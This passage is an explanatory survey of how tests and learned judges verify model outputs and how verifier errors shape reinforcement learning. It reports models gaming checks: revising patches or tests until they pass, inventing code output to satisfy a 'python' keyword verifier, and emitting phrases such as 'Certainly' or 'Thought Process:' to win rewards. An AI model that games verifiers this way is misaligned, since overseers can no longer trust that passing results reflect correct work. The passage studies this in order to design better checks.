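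A stronger model's wrong programs can be more likely to pass the tests even when a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong. Suppose GPT-4o is right on 85 of 100 attempts and Vicuna-7B on 10, and the tests accept every correct program. About 5 of GPT-4o's 15 wrong programs also pass, so roughly 5% of its passing programs are wrong. Only one or two of Vicuna-7B's 90 wrong programs pass, but because it writes just 10 correct ones, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. The stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, as they were for judges of maths solutions, but it makes far fewer of them.

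How strict a verifier should be depends on how many attempts there are to choose from. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar tested a language model that scored patches from an open coding agent. With one attempt per issue, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected patches were correct and there was nothing to submit in their place. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold worked better than a lenient one.

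A system can also submit the highest-scoring attempt instead of any attempt that passes. On MATH-500, choosing by a score that combined many judges gave the right answer 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when choosing among answers that a judge had accepted. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, choosing by the same score gave the right answer about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when using a single call to a judge.

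Adding a second model usually helps less than expected, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Splitting the attempts on MATH between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 it would have added if the two models had failed independently.

### Revising until the tests pass

Coding agents often write their own tests, because new issues rarely come with them, and then revise their code until it passes. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) examined how much such a pass proves, using 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two systems used the same language model, one to write a patch for each task and the other to write a test from the issue. The researchers then ran the benchmark's own tests, which neither system had seen.

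With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the first patches passed the model-written test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the withheld tests. The other 220 patches went through up to 15 rounds of revision, in which the model read the test and its error messages and could change the patch, the test or both. This produced 22 more passes, but 14 of them failed the withheld tests, which raised the failure rate among all passing patches to 25.5% (64 of 251). For GPT-4o, the failure rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

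The other eight revised patches passed the withheld tests. One of them had already passed before revision, and revision broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was small, at five tasks. But revision also added more wrong patches with a passing test than correct ones.

In one example, Django's admin pages displayed stored JSON data with Python's single quotes instead of JSON's double quotes. The model-written test checked one ordinary value. The revised patch displayed that value correctly but showed a blank for data that couldn't be converted to JSON. The withheld test required such data to appear as plain text.

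A test stops being independent evidence once a model has used it to revise its code. If the shop's discount function fails the test at 100, the model might change "greater than 100" to "greater than 99". The function would then pass the tests at 50, 100 and 200 but wrongly discount an order of 99.50. A new test at 99.50 would reveal the error. If the developer shows the model that result and asks for another revision, the new test is no longer independent either, and checking the next version requires another test.

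In the odds rule, revision raises P(pass given wrong). If a loop always continued until the tests passed, every program would pass, right or wrong, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. The revisions may still have improved the program, but the final pass would add no evidence that it is correct. In the experiment, 22% of the patches that passed without revision failed the withheld tests, compared with 64% of those that passed only after revision. The revised patches were probably for harder tasks, so revision may not explain the whole difference.

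Hiding a test's code isn't enough if the model still receives the results. When Ahmed and colleagues told Claude only whether its patch had passed, 14 more patches passed, but 8 of them failed the withheld tests. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend withholding both a test's content and its results until the final patch is chosen. They also point out that if the same model wrote the patch and the hidden test, it may have misread the issue in the same way for both.

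Better tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. When the researchers gave Claude the benchmark's own tests for each issue, 223 patches passed them, but 13 of these broke behaviour that the project's other tests cover. The number of solved tasks rose by only 14.

### How random errors affect training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question, a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the average reward for that question. If three of eight answers pass, the model becomes more likely to write answers like those three and less likely to write answers like the other five. If all eight get the same reward, that question has no effect on the model.

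A verifier's errors are random, in the sense used here, if their chance depends only on whether the answer is correct and not on how the model wrote it. The effect of such errors depends on

*J* = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

For the verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, *J* is 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85.

Suppose a share *p* of the answers in a large group are correct. Wrong answers earn an average reward equal to the false positive rate, and correct ones earn *J* more than that. The group's average reward is therefore the false positive rate plus *pJ*. Subtracting it leaves the learning signal:

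- for a correct answer, *J*(1 − *p*)
- for a wrong answer, −*Jp*

With a perfect verifier, *J* is 1 and the signals are 1 − *p* and −*p*. Random errors multiply both by *J*. If *J* is positive, the model still learns in the right direction but more slowly. If *J* is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often and the average signal disappears. If *J* is negative, training favours wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi note that this result is exact only when the algorithm just subtracts the average reward. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which adds another factor.

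A verifier's value for training can therefore differ from its value for choosing an answer. Two entailment verifiers in an earlier example both had a balanced accuracy of 77.5%, which gives a *J* of 0.55, so in this theory they are equally useful for training if their errors are random. But a pass multiplied the odds by 2.4 for one and by 12 for the other, so the second is much better for deciding which answer to submit.

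Rad and colleagues (2026) developed this theory in *Rate or Fate?* and tested it on code generation. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model learned when *J* was positive, stopped learning when *J* was zero and collapsed when *J* was negative, as predicted. But false positives hurt performance somewhat more than false negatives at the same *J*. When *J* was 0.3, the model scored 14.6 if most errors were false positives and 16.0 if most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

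Some models can learn despite many random reward errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, reducing *J* to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with accurate rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were wrong, although a *J* of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

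A model's improvement in training doesn't prove that its verifier works. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which random rewards, with a *J* of zero, produced large gains on MATH-500 through a side effect of GRPO.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Most real verifiers make systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the answer. A model can learn to produce or avoid that feature, so the verifier's error rates change during training, and a *J* measured at the start may soon be out of date.

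In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% in preliminary runs with the perfect verifier.

In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code, not just add the word to an ordinary solution, and they made up the code's output because they had no way to run it. For the sum above, one such answer was −33.054 instead of 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the verifier made no errors.

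When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The models put the word at the start of a normal solution, so it didn't interfere with the arithmetic. But once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer passed, so training on the rewards no longer improved accuracy.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. What mattered most was how often the model used the phrase before training and whether answers containing it were more or less accurate than the model's other answers. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with less accurate answers and to a plateau if they went with more accurate ones. Rare phrases that went with less accurate answers had little effect, because the model stopped using them as it learned to give correct answers.

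The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one, and accuracy levelled off early. The researchers then made the verifier stricter by accepting near misses on only one side, which must have lowered its initial false positive rate. The results got worse, especially for OLMo3-7B, apparently because the rewards now pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

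Systematic false negatives did less damage. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to make errors. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. A model can't find a workaround like these if the verifier rejects everything on some subject, because no answer on that subject earns a reward.

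Real false negatives can still lower the final result. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with a rule-based maths checker scored 51.8, compared with 54.5 when TinyV corrected the checker's false negatives.

Using an accurate verifier in one of every ten training steps was enough to avoid most of the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the planted phrase and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

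### Leaky tests that did little measurable harm

Zhang studied naturally occurring false positives by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP programming tasks for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests for rewards, about three per task, and five used about 105 extra tests per task from MBPP+. Zhang then used extra tests to score both groups of models on 292 other tasks from MBPP and HumanEval.

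Training with the weaker tests raised the average training reward by 8.37 percentage points relative to training with the stricter ones. On the other tasks, the models trained with stricter tests were only 0.20 points better, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance to count a difference of up to 1.5 points as harmless.

Of the 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the extra ones, an audit confirmed 47.6% as wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, such as invalid inputs.

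The model doesn't seem to have learned to write the wrong programs. Their share of the rewarded programs was already at its long-run level in the first steps and didn't grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. On the task that produced the most lasting false positives, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong differed from one another, so the model hadn't settled on one trick.

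This is partly because GRPO compares each program with the others in its group. When correct and wrong programs in a group both pass, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the wrong ones. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was wrong, and the algorithm reinforced those mistakes.

The result limits how large the harm could be but doesn't rule it out. Training improved these models by about 2 to 3 points on the unseen MBPP tasks and less than 2 on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain. A later analysis found that the models trained with weaker tests did 1.6 points worse on the 47 unseen tasks whose tests were leaky. That difference depended heavily on five tasks and wasn't clearly repeated in two other model families.

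### What decides between harm and inflation

The results of the two experiments can both be right, because a model could exploit one verifier's errors much more widely than the other's. The word "python" worked on every sum, so one habit could earn rewards across the whole training set. A gap in MBPP's tests usually affects only one task. If a program passes because nobody tested an empty list, that doesn't teach the model how to pass another task's tests. This makes a general trick harder to find, and the flat error rate in Zhang's runs suggests that the models didn't find one.

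A natural error can be easy to exploit if it applies to many questions. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, which came to reward gibberish, had such a flaw. Gupta and Joshi describe another judge that tended to accept answers opening with a phrase that sounded like reasoning. After a model was trained against it, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With a third judge, training on maths problems collapsed in only five of ten runs, mostly into empty answers, so whether a flaw causes collapse can depend on whether the model happens to produce answers that exploit it.

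Such flaws can be easy to find by trial and error. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* found several by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many odd inputs to provoke mistakes. A simple search then chose among ready-made maths answers, guided only by the flawed checker's verdicts. It ended with an average reward of 0.97, but only 15% of its answers were correct. No language model was trained in this test, so it shows only that a simple search could easily find the flaw.

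A developer can look for both kinds of error before training. Zhang took 16 answers per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The count predicted well which tasks would later give undeserved rewards (rank correlation 0.80). On the tasks it flagged, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the rest. But the count couldn't predict how much harm those rewards would do, and 16 answers may miss a trick that the model rarely uses before training.

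Much of this evidence comes from small models, and several of them belong to the Qwen family. Zhang's main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the two replications used a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Egashira and colleagues used one Qwen model and one OLMo model, the larger with 7 billion parameters. Lv and colleagues' most tolerant model was Qwen2.5-7B, which Huang and colleagues also used in their training runs. Results from one family may not hold for another, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random errors. A larger model might also write exploitable answers that these small ones never produced. Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has directly measured how often this happens as a model improves during training.

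## Matching checks to requirements and combining them

One check rarely covers everything a person wants from a request. The clerk's invoice needs valid JSON, correct quantities and an accurate sentence, and no single verifier can test all three. Someone has to decide which check covers which requirement and how to combine their verdicts into one.

### Assigning a check to each requirement

A developer can do this in four steps:

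1. List the requirements, including the ones nobody wrote down. It helps to ask what would go wrong later if the output were wrong, such as a bad stock count or a late payment.
2. Give each requirement the strongest check that can observe it, meaning a check whose verdict changes when an output breaks that requirement.
3. Mark every requirement that no executable check can observe.
4. Send the marked ones to a learned verifier or a person.

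Planting an error that violates a requirement shows whether a check can detect it. For example, the sum check passes the clerk's record with one item at 59.70, so it can't detect wrong quantities.

Jarmak's similar rule for coding agents is to send each kind of error to the simplest mechanism that can detect it. The simplest check is often also the strongest. A language model could add up the invoice lines, but a short script will do it without mistakes.

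For the invoice, the result might look like this:

| Requirement | Check | Oracle | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounting system can read the record | Parser and schema | The schema | The schema may lack a field the system needs |
| The amounts add up | Recompute the lines, tax and total | Arithmetic and the 8% rate | Errors that cancel out, such as one item at 59.70 |
| Quantities match what arrived | Compare with the delivery note | The delivery note | Someone may have miscounted the goods |
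| The business hasn't already paid | Search past payments for the invoice number | The payment records | The supplier may have reissued the invoice under a new number |
| Payment leaves on the right day | Return the payment term as fields, then calculate the date in code | The invoice and the delivery date | The model may misread the term when it fills in the fields |
| The summary agrees with the invoice | Entailment verifier, one claim at a time | The invoice text | The verifier may accept a close but wrong claim |
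| The summary includes what the clerk needs | The clerk reads it | The clerk's judgement | The clerk may skim it |

The original specification didn't cover the fourth row, and the fifth works only if the developer adds the extra fields to the specification. The model could still enter "30 days" and "invoice date", so the entailment verifier should check those fields against the invoice too.

Rashno and Zulkernine (2026) divide the work in much the same way in *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation*. Their system describes a speaker's emotions from video and cites its evidence. Ordinary code checks that each cited frame exists and contains a face, and recalculates figures such as pitch to check that they match to within 15%. An entailment classifier then judges whether the cited evidence supports each claim. The classifier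 is needed because code can't determine whether a face looks frustrated, but it doesn't have to check that the frame exists because the code has already done so.

The classifier agreed with human labels on 84% of 56 test pairs, so its true agreement rate could plausibly be from 72% to 91%. The researchers run these checks only on predictions they already know to be wrong, to find out which part of the system failed. Their results therefore don't show how well the combination would filter new outputs.

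### Two checks that must both pass

Suppose an output must pass both a test suite and a model judge, and each accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, 90.25% of correct outputs pass both (0.95 × 0.95), and 1% of wrong ones do (0.10 × 0.10). Passing both then multiplies the odds that an output is correct by about 90, which raises a 5% prior to about 83%. If the two always err on the same outputs, the judge adds nothing, and passing both raises the prior to about 33%, the same as passing the tests alone.

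Real checks usually fall somewhere between these cases. If the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, among correct outputs and among wrong ones, then

wrong outputs that pass both = 0.10² + *ρ* × 0.10 × 0.90

correct outputs that pass both = 0.95² + *ρ* × 0.95 × 0.05

| Correlation | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Chance that a passing output is correct (5% prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
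| 0 (independent) | 1% | 9.75% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 7.85% | 51% |
| 1 (same outputs) | 10% | 5% | 33% |

Two independent checks catch more wrong outputs than two correlated ones, but they also reject more correct outputs, because a correct output has two separate chances to fail. A correlation of 0.4 removes nearly two-thirds of the improvement from 33% to 83%.

Before adding a check, a developer should therefore measure it on wrong outputs that the existing check accepted. In this example, the judge accepts 10% of those outputs if the two checks' errors are independent, 46% if their correlation is 0.4, and all of them if both checks accept the same wrong outputs. In all three cases, it accepts 10% of wrong outputs overall.

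### Nine judges with about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether asking several models and taking a majority vote provides independent checks. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, labelled 1,000 sentence pairs as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Kohli compared their answers with the majority label from 100 people.

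The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

For nine judges (*k* = 9), the result is 2.18. At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise it above about 2.6.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous pairs, compared with 9.1% for this panel. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all pairs, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On two other sets of sentences and a test of choosing the better of two responses, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. A developer needs labelled examples, though, to find out which judge is best.

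Using models from different companies didn't help much. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94, and weighting their votes by accuracy barely changed the results.

Some of the shared errors may be reasonable answers that all nine judges gave and a debatable majority label marked wrong, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. The study covers classification and preference tasks, so judges of code or proofs may be more or less correlated.

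Newer models also made correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs the three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.41 independent ones. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but wrong reference labels could explain part of the correlation, since judges that chose correctly would all be marked wrong on the same pairs.

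Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors less correlated. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Effective votes measure how much the judges repeat one another, and a weak judge can be independent of the others but still often wrong.

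Treating votes as independent can also make one system look better than another when the evidence is weak. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs. Five small open models judged each pair twice, with a different prompt each time, giving ten votes per pair. In up to 28% of the sets, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as separate observations found a significant difference, but a test that treated each pair as one observation did not.

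Asking two more models about the summary's payment claim would therefore probably add little. Calculating the due date in code is a better second check because it uses a different method.

### Which check goes first

If an output must pass both checks and neither uses the other's result, their order affects only the total compute, not the verdict. It makes sense to start with the check that needs less compute, which is usually the executable one. In a batch of 2,000 outputs, 5% of them correct, the test suite passes 285, so the judge has to evaluate only one in seven. If the judge's errors are independent of the tests' errors, about 90 correct outputs and 19 wrong ones pass both checks.

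Answer checkers often use a model to recover correct answers that rule-based checks reject. TinyV and the hybrid verifier from Huang and colleagues both do this.

The proportion of recovered answers that are correct depends heavily on how common correct answers are overall. Suppose the rules accept 90% of correct answers and no wrong ones. A model then rechecks the rejected answers and recovers 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, with errors independent of the rules' errors. About 90% of the recovered answers are correct if 90% of all answers are correct, but only about 5% are if 5% of all answers are correct. Answers that passed the rules are correct in both cases, so the system should record which check accepted each answer.

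In a third arrangement, a model writes tests and a computer runs them. Anyone can repeat the run, but the expected results are the model's guesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the reference patch.

Before a correct fix exists, a developer can confirm that a new test fails on the faulty code, but not that it passes on the fixed code. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) points out that even a test that meets both conditions may cover only one form of the problem and lead a model to a partial fix.

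Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark of 619 tasks and more than 82,000 candidate patches that measures how well generated tests separate correct patches from wrong ones. In the best configuration, the generated tests failed on the old code and passed on the reference solution in 59.29% of tasks. They also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every wrong one in only 9.21%. The second standard gets harder to meet as the pool of patches grows, and the benchmark labels patches using official tests that may themselves be wrong.

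### The price of a strict filter

In *SWT-Bench*, Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) used generated tests to filter code fixes. The coding agent SWE-agent wrote both a fix and tests for each issue, and the researchers kept a fix only if all of its tests passed. Of the fixes that remained, 47.8% were correct by the benchmark's own tests, more than double the share without the filter. But the filter also discarded 80% of the correct fixes.

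The agent's weakness at writing tests probably explains much of this loss. SWE-agent with GPT-4 correctly fixed 50 of 276 issues, but wrote a valid test for only 7 of those 50. It wrote valid tests for 44 issues overall. Current models write better code and probably better tests, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

Whether the filter is worth using depends on what happens to the discarded fixes. With the filter, a maintainer who reads every patch would read about two per correct fix instead of more than four. A system that has to submit something for every issue would lose most of its correct answers.

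Filters can also change which patch a system submits. Wu and colleagues describe a comparison of ten repair tools whose top-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases. The filter PATCH-SIM, which rejects patches according to how they change the program's behaviour during tests, reduced this to 127, while another filter, PRISM, raised it to 185. A filter can raise the number by removing wrong patches that rank above a correct one, as long as it doesn't remove too many correct patches.

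### Choosing patches with tests and a learned verifier

A system can use both kinds of verifier to rank patches instead of rejecting them outright. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model make 26 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue. At least one attempt passed the benchmark's tests on 64.4% of the issues, which is the highest score that any method of choosing among the attempts could reach. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed.

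| How the system chose a patch | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 34.4% |
| Learned verifier only | 42.8% |
| Tests only | 43.7% |
| Learned verifier and the project's existing tests | 47.4% |
| Learned verifier, existing tests and newly written tests | 51.0% |

In the full version, the learned verifier gives each patch a score between 0 and 1, and the system keeps only the highest-scoring patches. From these, it selects the ones that pass the most existing tests and ranks them by how many newly written tests they pass, using the learned score to break ties.

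The two verifiers have different weaknesses. On most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones, so many patches tied. On a few issues, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. Applying the tests only to the learned verifier's high-scoring patches limited this damage and added 1.2 points.

The learned verifier depends partly on the coding agent's account of its work. When it received the patch without the record of the agent's steps, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. For one wrong SymPy patch, it gave the most weight to text that included the agent's remark that the fix worked. Tests are a useful complement because the agent's confidence doesn't affect whether they pass.

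Extra tests were also a better use of computing than extra patches. Increasing the number of patches from 16 to 21 raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the test-writing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%.

A later paper, *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), used a learned verifier to choose among 32 attempted patches per issue without running any tests. This raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. But verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could make results worse as the number of attempts grew, because one undeserved high score is enough to select a wrong patch.

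Verifiers that helped choose patches didn't always work as training rewards. Two early verifiers improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but when the researchers used them as rewards, one model improved steadily and the other's training collapsed. The verifier used in the collapsed run was worse at separating correct from wrong attempts overall, and its scores were less accurate as probabilities. Training with the finished verifier reached a success rate 3 points higher than training with test results alone.

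All of these percentages count patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Shum and colleagues also used test results to label the verifier's training examples, so the verifier and the benchmark may miss the same kinds of wrong patch.

### What a report of a pass should contain

"All tests passed" doesn't tell a reader which tests ran or what they checked. Wu and colleagues propose recording five kinds of evidence for each verdict on a patch. Here is what that might look like for the shop's discount function after a model has repaired it:

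| Evidence | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tests | Who wrote them, and what the model saw while it worked | A maintainer wrote all three. The model saw the test at 100 and its result |
| Behaviour covered | Inputs and properties tested | Orders of 50, 100 and 200. No refunds, gift cards or rounding |
| Oracle | Where the expected results came from | The shop's written rule |
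| Integrity of execution | Versions, and which tests ran, failed, timed out or were skipped | All three ran once on the final code, with none skipped |
| How labels were decided | The rule for calling a patch correct, who applied it, and any disagreement | Passed the tests. Nobody has reviewed the code |

The five entries can't be combined into a single score, because a perfectly recorded test run doesn't make up for a guessed expected result, and a good oracle doesn't help if the test never ran. In this example, a reader can see that the repair might still discount an order of 60.

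The same profile, with small changes, works for a learned verifier. For the invoice summary, the report would name the model and its instructions, list the claims it checked, and identify the invoice as the source. It would also give the verifier's error rates on similar labelled claims, because without them readers have little basis for trusting a verdict of "supported".

Wu and colleagues also recommend reporting how many candidates the system produced, how it chose one and what resources the checking used. Reports should count uncertain cases separately and shouldn't record a timeout as a wrong answer.

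Evaluators should report whether a check used a reference solution. Researchers auditing old issues can compare a patch with the developers' fix, but a maintainer with a new issue has no such fix. An error rate measured with the reference solution may therefore be lower than the rate in everyday use.

The paper that proposes the profile doesn't measure whether two people would fill it in the same way or whether it leads to better decisions. It suggests testing combinations of checks by adding one check at a time to a fixed set of patches and recording the new faults found, the correct patches rejected and the time spent. A developer could do the same with a few hundred labelled outputs and drop any check that finds almost no faults the others miss.
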